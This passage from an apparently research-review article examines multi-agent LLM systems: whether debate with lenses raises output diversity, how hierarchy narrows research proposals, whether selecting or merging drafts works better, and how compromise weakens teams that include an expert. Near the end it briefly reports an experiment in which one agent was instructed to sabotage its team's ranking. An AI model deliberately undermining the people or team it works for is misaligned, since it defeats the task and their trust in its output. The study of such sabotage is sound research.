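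The baselines include self-refinement, where one agent revises its own draft, and voting, where the judge chooses among five independent drafts. Each table cell shows the quality score, then the Vendi score, for Qwen3-8B.

| | Scientific ideas | Essays | Household problems | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.5 / 2.54 | 73.7 / 1.52 | 64.2 / 1.52 | 74.9 / 2.24 |
| Self-refinement | 69.7 / 2.59 | 74.7 / 1.58 | 68.2 / 1.53 | 76.6 / 2.25 |
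| Voting | 67.2 / 2.58 | 74.2 / 1.54 | 66.9 / 1.52 | 76.5 / 2.21 |
| Standard debate | 74.0 / 2.47 | 80.6 / 1.47 | 76.3 / 1.48 | 80.2 / 2.21 |
| Debate with personas | 72.2 / 2.58 | 82.3 / 1.67 | 76.6 / 1.53 | 81.4 / 2.27 |
| Creative-MAD | 71.5 / 3.04 | 82.8 / 2.24 | 76.4 / 1.67 | 80.4 / 2.68 |

Creative-MAD had the highest diversity on every benchmark. Its average Vendi score was 26% higher than standard debate's with Qwen3-8B and 23% higher with Gemma-3-12B. These gains are much larger than the loss of diversity caused by standard debate. Creative-MAD also needs no more compute. Both kinds of debate make 16 model calls per session, and Creative-MAD's agents read about 30% fewer tokens because they see fewer drafts.

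The scores may look low for a scale that goes up to 5 because answers to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between such answers, and five texts with a similarity of 0.7 to one another have a Vendi score of only about 2.4. This is a rough guide, since Schaeffer and colleagues used a different embedding model, but it shows that a score of 2.5 can represent more than two and a half ideas. The ranking of methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers. It stayed much the same when Nguyen and colleagues tried five embedding models on the scientific ideas. In a small human test, annotators also found Creative-MAD's set of outputs more diverse than standard debate's for 35 of 40 prompts.

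Quality was mostly similar to that of standard debate. The one clear exception was on scientific ideas with Qwen3-8B, where Creative-MAD scored 2.5 points lower, a third of what debate had gained over a single agent. A later comparison gives a score of 72.6 instead of 71.5 for what appears to be the same set-up, which would make the loss smaller. With Gemma-3-12B, the difference on this benchmark was only 0.3 points.

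### What each part contributes

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the two parts separately with Qwen3-8B. Lenses alone produced much more diversity than standard debate, and more than debate with personas. Agents with personas started out as varied as agents with lenses but converged about as fast as agents with neither. Reading distant peers also raised diversity on its own. Those agents started out more alike because they had no lenses to vary their first drafts, but they converged more slowly than agents with only lenses. Combining lenses with distant peers produced the most diversity.

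Another test kept the lenses and varied which two drafts each agent read. On scientific ideas, the Vendi score was 2.75 when agents read the two drafts most similar to their own, 2.88 with two random drafts and 3.04 with the two most distant. Standard debate scored 2.47, so reading similar drafts achieved about half of the total gain over standard debate, and reading random ones achieved about 70%. Distance mattered more on household problems, where the three scores were 1.52, 1.59 and 1.67, against 1.48 for standard debate. Quality hardly changed with the selection rule.

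Reading fewer drafts seems to help only up to a point. Diversity was highest when each agent read a single distant draft, but quality dropped noticeably. Quality was best with two drafts, and diversity fell further with three.

### Conflict or separation

The poets are called foes, but their aims are compatible, and the setup only keeps them apart. If a poem by A is unlike a poem by B, both agents have done what they were told. They also share no output, since each keeps its own poems.

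Creative-MAD comes closer to conflict. Only one draft survives, and agents with different lenses would take it in different directions, so they disagree in the sense used here. But the disagreement is mild. Agents briefly critique the drafts they read and then borrow from them. They do not have to defend their own idea, and they gain nothing if the judge selects it.

The experiment also omits the comparison that would best isolate the effect of the exchange, in which five agents with different lenses write independently and a judge picks one draft. The voting baseline had no lenses. If adding them produced the same diversity, the prompts would explain it rather than the interaction between agents. This is plausible because Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increases measured diversity without any debate. Quality would probably be lower, since debate scored higher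 than voting in all the main comparisons.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, tested an arrangement that keeps criticism but limits copying. Three writers draft science fiction stories of about 300 words and comment on one another's first drafts. Each then revises alone, without seeing how the others responded to comments. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote the stories, GPT-4o gave them an average of 4.00 out of 5 across five criteria. The average was 3.84 for a discussion in which writers kept reading one another's new drafts, 3.74 for debate and 3.54 for a single agent.

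This suggests that agents can criticise one another without having to converge, but the systems compared differed in more than one way. The reviewers had personas and the debaters did not. The discussion group had personas but its members did not write explicit reviews, so the advantage over discussion could come from the criticism, the privacy or both. Li and colleagues also measured novelty as distance from a collection of classic science fiction rather than as diversity across runs, so a system that wrote the same unusual story every time would score well.

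### Whether the quality scores could reveal a loss

Some of Creative-MAD's diversity comes from off-task answers, which raise the Vendi score because they are unlike the others. One prompt asked how to carry a large antique lamp using a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. The answer began, "The lamp is not too big, it is too valuable", and never explained how to carry it. Another prompt asked for a haiku and got an essay about the nature of haiku. Nguyen and colleagues present these as examples of a recurring failure but do not report how often it happens.

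The quality score should fall in these cases, but the criteria don't guarantee it. The essay judge scored persuasiveness, novelty and logical coherence, with no separate score for answering the question. One prompt asked whether the writer would prefer to study at home or at a traditional school. A single agent chose home and got 7.00 out of 10. Creative-MAD's two sample answers proposed a mixture instead of choosing, and they got 9.00 and 8.67. The judge praised the first for going "beyond the binary choice". These examples are hand-picked, but Creative-MAD also had its highest quality score and its largest diversity gain with Qwen3-8B on essays.

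Other judges sometimes disagreed about the size of a loss. On a sample of 50 household problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Creative-MAD 30.9, standard debate 35.2 and a single agent 26.9, so by its scores Creative-MAD lost about half of debate's gain over the single agent. GPT-5.4 put Creative-MAD slightly ahead of standard debate, at 36.8 against 36.2. Nguyen and colleagues correctly report that the judges ranked the six methods similarly, but similar rankings can hide a large difference in score between two adjacent methods.

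Their human tests support the results for debate in general but are less informative about Creative-MAD. The main judge agreed with the majority of three annotators in 81% of 120 comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Those comparisons were between debate and a single agent, where differences in quality tend to be large. When annotators compared Creative-MAD directly with standard debate, they preferred Creative-MAD for 9 prompts and standard debate for 10, and called the other 21 a tie. With only 19 clear preferences, the true share favouring standard debate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 76%.

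Originality is probably the hardest quality for a model to judge. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model and human ratings of stories written by people and found no significant correlation for novelty, surprise, usefulness or effectiveness. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), model judges preferred research questions by GPT-5.5, while experts preferred those based on human authors' work and often found GPT-5.5's questions narrow. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that plausible changes to a judge's prompt can shift its accuracy in comparing the novelty of two ideas by more than 50 percentage points.

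These findings do not show that Creative-MAD made the outputs worse. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that model judges may undervalue unusual work, in which case the method would be better than its scores. A more informative test would calculate diversity only for outputs that do what the prompt asked, which would exclude the essay about haiku.

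## Seniority and hierarchy in groups that write research proposals

The rival poets and the debaters with fixed lenses had equal standing. In a human research group, a student may keep quiet about an idea because the professor has already chosen a direction. Chen and colleagues tested whether similar deference narrows the output of LLM agents. They varied the seniority and roles of agents that wrote research proposals together, and collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 machine-learning topics, such as robotics and causal reasoning. They ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each setting. No agent had its own reward, so any conflict was disagreement about the research.

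At the start of a session, each agent gets a role. The agents, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, then discuss the topic for four rounds and can search for published papers. In the fifth round, one of them acts as editor and merges the discussion into a proposal with a hypothesis, a method and an experiment plan. A dissenting idea therefore reaches the proposal only if the editor includes it.

### Five kinds of group

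- In the naive group, the agents have no defined roles or ranks.
- In the leader-led group, an experienced leader gives each of two collaborators a task in every round, then writes the proposal.
- The horizontal group consists of three first-year PhD students.
- The interdisciplinary group consists of experienced researchers in AI, biology and medicine, with no leader.
- The vertical group has a senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a first-year student. The senior expert writes the proposal.

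The table gives each group's Vendi score (the effective number of distinct proposals) across all topics and its average quality ratings out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the proposals and also produced the ratings, from 60 proposals per group.

| | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader-led | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
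| Vertical | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Naive | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The students produced the most varied proposals, and the interdisciplinary experts produced the most highly rated ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the experts' lead of 0.62 points in quality does not make up for their much lower diversity. But a percentage difference in diversity (Vendi score) is not comparable to a difference in points on a rating scale. The 0.62-point lead is also large, at about 1.5 standard deviations, because the judge gave most proposals similar overall scores.

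The students' proposals were also the least novel individually, but the most diverse as a set. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes novelty as the distance between one idea and existing knowledge, and diversity as the breadth of a set of ideas. Proposals can therefore differ from one another even when each is close to existing knowledge.

Some of the quality gap probably comes from the editors' instructions. The student editor's instructions were not to write beyond its experience level, and to limit the proposal's ambition if the discussion lacked depth. The editors in the interdisciplinary and vertical groups had to add a new idea that went beyond the discussion. Those two groups scored highest for novelty and overall quality, but the experiment can't show how much of their advantage came from the discussion.

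Other judges also rated the experts higher. *Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a very similar set-up, used Qwen3-32B and o1-mini as judges. Qwen3-32B gave interdisciplinary groups 8.52, students 7.73 and a single agent 7.75. The students' lead in workability is less consistent across judges. DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini rated the students' proposals the most workable, but Qwen3-32B rated them below those of the interdisciplinary, vertical and leader-led groups.

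### Diversity within a topic and between topics

The Vendi scores in the table pool proposals on all 20 topics. They reflect both how much proposals on the same topic differ and how far apart the topics are. With this similarity measure and equal numbers of proposals per topic, the two parts multiply:

pooled score = typical score within a topic × separation between topics

Within a topic, the students' proposals had an average diversity of 2.76 and the interdisciplinary experts' proposals 2.20, so the students' were 25% more diverse rather than 74%. The separation factor is therefore about 2.9 for the students and 2.1 for the experts.

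The experts' topics were probably similar because the same three specialists took part in every session. They brought biology and medicine into a session on robotics and another on learning theory. The most frequent words in the group's titles included "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological". On neuroscience, the experts' titles repeatedly combined multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and medical use, while the students' titles ranged from memory replay in the hippocampus to alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks.

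Chen and colleagues suggest that distinct expert roles lead agents to converge on safe generalities. A simpler explanation for much of the effect is that every session combined the same disciplines. Choosing different specialists for each session would help distinguish between these explanations.

The other groups also rank differently when scored within topics. The leader-led group had the second-highest pooled score but averaged only 2.29 within a topic, below the vertical group's 2.53. This is why Chen and colleagues can describe leader-led groups as collapsing despite their high pooled score.

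The naive group is harder to rank because the appendices imply two scores for it, 1.66 and 3.09. The prompts may have differed, since one appendix describes these agents as senior AI researchers while the main text gives them no roles. The 1.66 could also be a labelling error, since it is almost identical to a score reported for GPT-5.1 groups.

### Evidence of deference

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity under a leader to junior agents deferring to the leader's framing instead of proposing another direction. In one neuroscience session, the leader asked one collaborator to cover applications of brain imaging and the other its limitations. The second began with "Building on Collaborator 1's point", and nobody suggested another subject. The final proposal was about brain imaging for memory and decision-making disorders. By contrast, a student in a horizontal session on causal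 reasoning asked how researchers cope when they don't know the true causes in a system, a problem nobody had raised.

Openings such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" appeared in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and ones such as "I disagree" in fewer than 1%. Chen and colleagues give no matching figures for the students, who may have been just as polite. The collaborators' prompt also required them to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas, so some of the apparent deference is instruction-following.

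Another measure compares each turn with the opening of the session. The average similarity was 0.63 between collaborators' turns and the leader's opening, and 0.44 between students' turns and the first student's opening. This fits the explanation that collaborators defer to the leader, but judging by the word counts, the comparison covered about two collaborator turns per leader-led session and five student turns per horizontal session. If conversations drift over time, the longer student discussions would be less similar to their openings even without any difference in deference.

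Experiments on other tasks suggest that a title alone has an inconsistent effect:

- Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had an ordinary agent and an authority figure discuss which of two texts was better. With GPT-4o on one dataset, the ordinary agent's agreement with an expert's first choice rose from 70.0% at the start to 76.3% by the fourth turn. With a judge instead of an expert, it slipped from 86.3% to 85.0%.
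- *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-nano deferred 76% of the time to a partner of equal status, but 37% of the time when its instructions said it was senior.
- In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), naming one agent the instructor and the others students did not make the instructor dominant.
- *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that agents conformed about as often to a norm that a few people had mentioned casually as to an executive order.

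Choi and colleagues found that authority figures had influence because they held their positions while ordinary agents changed theirs. When an authority figure took no clear position, the ordinary agent did not follow it. The leader in the proposal experiments had more direct influence, because it set the tasks and wrote the final text. Those powers probably mattered more than the experience it was described as having.

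### Senior agents without a leader

To check whether seniority itself reduces diversity, Chen and colleagues compared flat (leaderless) groups of three senior researchers with flat groups of three juniors. The senior groups' proposals were slightly more diverse, with an average within-topic score of 3.02 compared with 2.89 for the juniors. Chen and colleagues also varied the tone of the instructions, from "focus on X" to "what aspects interest you?", but this made no clear difference.

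Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows the range of proposals only when combined with hierarchy. The control rules out senior personas alone as a sufficient cause of the loss of diversity. There is also direct evidence that a leader reduces diversity. Flat groups of senior researchers scored 3.09 for diversity within a topic, compared with 2.29 for leader-led groups. The gap persisted when the researchers made the model's word choices more or less random.

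But the experiments don't show that the leader has to be an expert. A group of students led by another student might narrow just as much, but Chen and colleagues report no such group. Hierarchy also doesn't explain the interdisciplinary result well, because that group had no leader. Its agents were experts of similar rank, much like those in the flat senior groups that scored above 3.

Senior groups' small lead over junior groups in diversity, 0.13 points, is uncertain because it is smaller than some unexplained differences between randomness settings. Both kinds of group were 0.3 to 0.5 points more diverse at the lowest and highest settings than at the middle one, although less randomness should normally mean less variety. The middle results came from earlier runs, so something else may have changed between batches. In another test, where every agent could read the whole discussion, the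 seniors' lead was much larger (3.13 against 2.24), so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

### Mixing models

If copies of one model agree because they share the same habits, mixing models should reduce that agreement. Chen and colleagues gave the three roles to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran these mixed groups on five topics and compared their scores with the all-DeepSeek-V3 groups' averages over all 20. Mixed interdisciplinary groups had a within-topic score of 2.94, compared with 2.20 for all-DeepSeek-V3 groups. Mixed leader-led groups scored 2.62, compared with 2.29, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixed student groups scored slightly lower than all-DeepSeek-V3 student groups, at 2.64 compared with 2.76.

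The researchers take this as evidence that mixing models breaks the consensus that authority creates. However, the appendix describes the mixed interdisciplinary agents only as senior researchers. If these agents no longer had to bring in biology and medicine, that alone could explain the higher score, since flat groups of senior DeepSeek agents also scored about 3. When the researchers tested mixed student groups on all 20 topics, the score rose to 3.40, which contradicts the idea that student groups gain nothing from mixing models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) found only a small increase when it compared ten hypotheses from different models with ten from one model.

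### Larger groups

Chen and colleagues also increased the group size from three agents to seven. They divided the average within-topic Vendi score by the number of agents and found that this ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying back gives the totals:

- three agents: 1.03 × 3 ≈ 3.1
- seven agents: 0.47 × 7 ≈ 3.3

Total diversity rose by about 7%, with increases on 17 of the 20 topics. The intermediate scores were 3.22, 3.24 and 3.37, so the score fell slightly in the last step, from six agents to seven.

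The ratio makes larger groups look worse than they were. Each score is calculated from 50 finished proposals, one from each of 50 sessions, so its maximum is 50 regardless of group size, and there is no reason to expect one distinct proposal per agent. If diversity had stayed the same, dividing by seven instead of three would still have lowered the ratio from 1.03 to 0.44.

Increasing the group from three agents to seven added very little. If every agent reads the whole discussion, seven agents also read about five times as much text in total as three do, because there are more turns and each turn has a longer history. Quality does not seem to justify the extra reading either. In *Beyond Brainstorming*, groups of three, four and five agents had almost identical quality scores. Longer discussions raised novelty slightly but made the proposals less workable.

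### Who reads what, and when

A group's communication topology determines which agents can read which messages. In the standard form, agents speak in turn and read every message. Chen and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In the nominal group technique, borrowed from human meetings, the agents first write without seeing one another's ideas and then discuss them. In the subgroup method, a program randomly divides the agents into small groups each round, and each agent reads only the messages from groups it has belonged to.

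Blind writing produced the most varied ideas at the start of a session. In the later rounds, subgroups had the largest share of turns that a model rated as critical. Chen and colleagues conclude that protecting the agents' independence increases diversity.

In their comparison of finished proposals, however, senior groups scored 3.13 within a topic when everyone could read everything and 2.67 when they began with blind writing. The score was lower with blind writing on all 20 topics. Students scored about the same either way (2.24 and 2.20). GPT-5.1 groups also scored lower with blind writing (2.53 compared with 2.82). The leader in the blind-writing sessions also sat out two rounds of discussion, so blind writing was not the only change.

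Merging may explain why varied drafts led to similar proposals. Suppose each idea is a number, and agents running on the same model draw their first ideas from the same range. If the second and third agents build on the first agent's idea, ideas vary little within a session, but the result depends on one random starting point. If all three write independently and the editor averages their ideas, the initial ideas vary more within a session, but the results of different sessions have only a third as much variance. Cui and colleagues' finding that isolated agents repeat one another also fits this account. The account does not explain why the students' scores hardly changed.

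The ideas within Chen and colleagues' sessions also became more varied over the rounds, but this doesn't necessarily make the final proposal more unusual. For example, three agents might settle on brain imaging in the first round, then discuss scanner design, patient privacy and a clinical trial. Their contributions become more varied, but the proposal is still about brain imaging. If the model tends to start with brain imaging whenever the topic is neuroscience, most of the 50 sessions will produce brain imaging proposals.

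### When to prefer the experts

Diversity across sessions has little value for someone who needs a single proposal, and the interdisciplinary group is the better choice for overall quality. The students may be the better choice if the proposal has to be feasible with limited time or equipment, although the judges disagreed about this.

Running several sessions and keeping the best proposal does not necessarily favour the more diverse group. The students' quality scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If those scores were normally distributed, the best of ten student proposals would average about 8.3, still below the experts' average of 8.50. The experts' scores also varied more, which would increase their lead if they too kept the best of ten.

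Diversity matters more when someone will use several proposals. A funder that wants to support ten projects gains little from ten versions of the same idea, however good it is. Diversity also matters more when people will choose between the proposals using knowledge the judge lacks, because they need proposals that differ in substance.

In these experiments, adding a leader seems to improve quality too little to justify the loss of diversity. In *Beyond Brainstorming*, leader-led groups scored only 0.11 points higher on quality than leaderless ones with Qwen3-32B as the evaluator, and 0.02 points higher with o1-mini. The mixed-seniority group lost less diversity than the interdisciplinary one and scored nearly as well on quality.

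*IDEAgent* (2026) proposes searching for quality and diversity at the same time. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses a filtered Vendi score, which measures diversity after removing responses that are too ordinary or too poor. Applying such a filter to the students' proposals would show how much of their diversity comes from ideas worth pursuing.

### What embeddings miss

A Vendi score depends on the embedding model used to calculate it. With a different model, the students' pooled score fell from 8.08 to 5.85 and the interdisciplinary group's from 4.65 to 3.62. The students still ranked first and the interdisciplinary group last, but a score of about 8 is not a literal count of eight distinct ideas. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore compares systems only under the same embedding model.

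The distance between two proposals' embeddings can also reflect a difference in subject rather than a difference in idea. Two proposals that apply the same standard method to robots and to hospital records could have very different embeddings. But if one proposal predicts that replaying old examples helps a neural network remember them, and another predicts that it harms the network's memory, their embeddings would probably be similar because the proposals use nearly the same words.

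Alternatively, one could have a model group proposals with the same meaning, then count the groups. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses such a measure, but notes that the judge's standard for "the same" can vary with the prompt. For research proposals, experts could instead compare the hypotheses and the experiments that would test them. The five PhD students who checked the Vendi score for Chen and colleagues judged only which set of ideas was more diverse, not what made the ideas different.

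## When agents disagree at the end: choosing one draft or merging them

A session can end with selection, where someone picks one agent's draft, or with synthesis, where someone merges the drafts. Chen and colleagues' editor agents merged drafts, while the judges in Nguyen and colleagues' debates picked one. The choice matters most when the drafts differ widely. Suppose three agents draft the same story, and the lighthouse keeper drowns at the end of one draft, is rescued in another and goes missing in the third. Selection keeps one of these endings as written, but synthesis requires a new ending that uses all three.

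### The selection model

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, model selection with a few quantities. *M* is the average quality of a team's drafts, *O* is the expected quality of the best one, and *Q* is the expected quality of the draft that the selector picks. The selector's skill, *s*, is the share of the distance from average to best that the selector covers:

s = (Q − M) / (O − M)

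A selector that picks at random has a skill of 0, and one that always finds the best draft has a skill of 1. Rearranging the definition gives the quality of the output:

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

Suppose the drafts are worth 6, 7 and 9 out of 10. The average is 7.33 and the best is 9, so a selector with a skill of 0.5 gets 8.17 on average.

Now compare this team with three copies of one model. If the copies write equally good drafts, there is nothing to choose between, and the output has the model's usual quality, μ, whoever selects it. The diverse team does better when *s* × *O* + (1 − *s*) × *M* is greater than μ, which means that *s* has to exceed a threshold:

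s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

If the copies write drafts worth 8, the threshold is 0.67 / 1.67, or 0.4, and the copies are the better choice when the selector's skill is below that. If the copies write drafts worth 9, the threshold is 1 and the diverse team can't do better than the copies. Diversity therefore helps only when no single model reliably writes the best draft, for instance because one is better at tragedy and another at comedy.

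The same formula shows when a weak extra agent is worth having. Suppose a fourth agent writes drafts worth 2.5 in four sessions out of five and a draft worth 10 in the fifth, so that it averages 4. The expected best draft rises from 9 to 9.2, because the newcomer beats the 9 by one point in a fifth of sessions. But the average falls from 7.33 to 6.5. The change in output is

0.2 × s − 0.83 × (1 − s)

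which is positive only if *s* exceeds 0.83 / 1.03, or about 0.81.

The formula for *Q*, which Maryanskyy and colleagues present as an assumption, follows from the definition of *s*. Their analysis does assume that a selector's skill stays the same when the team changes, which may not hold. A selector that can't tell drafts of quality 6, 7 and 9 apart but always recognises the 2.5 as bad would do no worse with the fourth agent, although the formula predicts a loss of 0.83. The threshold of 0.81 is therefore too strict when bad drafts are easy to spot.

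### An experiment with selection and merging

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the model on 42 tasks in seven categories, such as coding, ethics and summarising. Six were creative, including a story told in letters, a cycle of poems and a retold myth. Each team had three agents. At the end of each session, either a panel of three other models compared the drafts in pairs and picked the winner, the agents voted for the best draft, or Claude Sonnet merged the drafts.

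The panel then compared each output with a single draft by Claude Opus. The table gives the share of these comparisons that the team won, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. The last column comes from two models that had no part in choosing the drafts.

| Team | Ending | Panel's verdict | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel picks | 0.929 | 0.726 |
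| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet merges | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The panel judged picking one draft better than merging the drafts by 0.631 (3.86 standard deviations), and picking did better on every task. The diverse team beat the three copies of Opus by 0.298 (2.71 standard deviations, or 2.07 by a more cautious calculation). Having the panel pick beat voting by 0.313 (1.61 standard deviations).

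These effects are inflated because the panel judged drafts it had chosen itself. With independent judges, the advantage of picking over merging fell to 0.299 and the advantage of diversity to 0.111. The order of the groups stayed nearly the same, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size. All the judges were models, and no human readers evaluated the stories and poems.

Merging may also have done poorly because Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote every merged text, while the draft used for comparison was by Opus. Having Sonnet rewrite a single Opus draft would show how much of the loss came from the change of writer.

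The advantage of diversity is uncertain for a similar reason. Drafts by Opus tied with other drafts by Opus, so the diverse teams must have won mainly when the panel picked another model's work. If an Opus draft wins half of its comparisons with other Opus drafts, the diverse teams' win rate of 0.929 means the panel chose Opus for at most 14% of the tasks. The panel may have preferred Gemini's writing, in which case Gemini alone could have done almost as well as the team. Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the teams with the best single model.

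The team with Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model, scored highest. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak draft makes the best one easier to recognise, which would increase the selector's skill. They had not planned this comparison in advance. Haiku also replaced GPT-5.4 instead of joining as a fourth agent, so the result doesn't test the formula for adding an agent.

Copies of one model can also produce different answers for a selector to choose from. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran the same model eight times on difficult web searches. A single run found the answer 27% of the time, but at least one of the eight found it 59% of the time.

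### Where merging does better

Merging can produce a text better than any of the drafts, which selection can't do. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) had a model merge five drafts and compared the result with the draft that a trained scoring model picked. On translations into German, Russian and Chinese, the merged text scored higher than the best of the five drafts, which corresponds to a skill above 1 in the selection model.

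Merging also won on most open-ended prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Some of that gain came from using a larger model to merge, because Command A, with 111 billion parameters, merged drafts from an 8-billion-parameter model. This is the reverse of the problem with Sonnet and Opus. But merging still beat selection in 9 of 11 languages when Command A merged its own drafts.

Lee and colleagues found that merging research reports worked much better than picking one. Their merging agent could read eight reports and search the notes behind each. With three models, the merged reports scored 45.3, 49.4 and 45.4 out of 100, compared with 37.7, 42.4 and 39.0 for the picked reports. But the selection method was weak, because it just picked the report with the highest stated confidence. A merging agent that could read only the finished reports did no better than this method with two of the three models.

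In these tasks, a text can combine the good parts of different drafts. A translator can use one draft's verb and another's idiom, and a report that collects facts from eight drafts satisfies more items on a marking checklist. A story can also combine some parts, such as one agent's setting and another's dialogue. But it can't end with both the lighthouse keeper's death and her rescue, and foreshadowing written for one ending will mislead readers if the story has the other.

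A model asked to merge several answers sometimes just picks one. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave agents optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a space, that a program could score exactly. The results were almost the same whether a model merged the solutions or a program took the highest-scoring one. On five of the seven tasks they examined, the merging model copied the best solution at least 80% of the time. That model could see the solutions' scores, but a model merging stories has no such scores to use.

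The best human-judged evidence on creative work comes from Hu and colleagues' problem-solving teams. Teams that merged an open discussion into one idea scored lower than teams that refined ideas iteratively and kept the highest-rated one. This only weakly supports selecting over merging, because the two procedures differed in much more than how they ended.

### Compromise in teams that have an expert

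Agents can also merge their views without an editor, by reaching a compromise through discussion. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of four agents with no assigned roles. Each agent first gave its own answer. The team then discussed the problem for four rounds and chose its final answer by majority vote. All the tasks had a correct answer, and none was creative.

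In two of the tasks, borrowed from research on human teams, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. One agent received expert reasoning about every item. A ranking's error was the sum of the distances between the items' positions and their correct ones. On the moon task, the informed agent's error was 14.8 when it worked alone, but its team's was 25.4, even though all the members knew who the expert was. Teams that didn't know had almost the same error, 25.1.

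Teams in which all four agents had the expert information had an error of only 16.2, so discussion itself was not the cause. On a third task, ranking candidates for student president, naming the expert lowered the error from 6.1 to 4.6, though the expert alone had an error of 2.5. These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024, so current agents may defer more sensibly.

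Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different and mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the percentage of questions that at least one member answered correctly before the discussion.

| | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
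| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

In the paper's table, teams that knew who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of the last column, not 6.3% to 41.1% as the conclusion states. The conclusion's percentages come from teams that did not know. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, their shortfall was (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1%. Both ranges are measured against the last column, not the best single model, which the teams that knew the expert beat on four of the five benchmarks.

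There is still evidence that the teams failed to defer to the expert. For each question, the researchers named an expert, choosing an agent with the right answer whenever there was one. A team that always copied that agent would have matched the result in the last column. Instead, the teams sometimes abandoned a correct answer during discussion.

### How compromise causes the loss

In one discussion of the moon task, an agent wanted to move a portable heater up to 7th place. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent then proposed 8th place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had a model label such moves in 30 conversations per task. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose members deferred more did better. On the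 yacht task, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Changing the instructions gave more direct evidence. An automatic search for better prompts produced one that instructed agents to copy the expert's ranking unless they had an exceptionally strong reason to change it. With this prompt, the error on the moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8, which closed two-thirds of the gap to the expert's own error of 13.6.

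Compromise should hurt larger teams more because the expert's opinion counts for less in the average. Suppose an item belongs in 12th place, and the expert puts it there but everyone else puts it 4th. If the team takes the average, a team of two places it 8th, a team of four 6th, and a team of eight 5th. In the experiments, the shortfall also grew with team size on all three tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was.

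Averaging also limits the harm a bad member can do. If three agents correctly put the item 12th and a saboteur puts it 1st, the average is about 9th. With seven correct agents, it is about 11th. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's result, but the teams' rankings got only slightly worse. They ran each version only three times, and the other agents may have rejected the saboteur's advice as absurd instead of compromising with it. No team had both an expert and a saboteur, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can resist a saboteur while listening to an expert.

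Averaging improves an answer when some agents err too high and others too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this on rough estimates of physical and geographical quantities. Averaging up to 30 answers from one model reduced the error by only about 6%, because the copies tended to be wrong in the same direction. A team of five different small models beat all its members, but on questions with one right answer, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member.

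### Choosing between stories

No member of a writing team has the correct ending, so the others have nobody to defer to, and endings such as a drowning and a rescue can't be averaged. The losses that Pappu and colleagues measured therefore don't carry over directly to fiction. The agents' tendency to compromise may still do harm if it makes the drafts alike before anyone chooses between them. Ann and colleagues found that after agents read one another's work for a single round, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229. When drafts are similar, *O* is closer to *M*, so even a skilled selector has little to gain.

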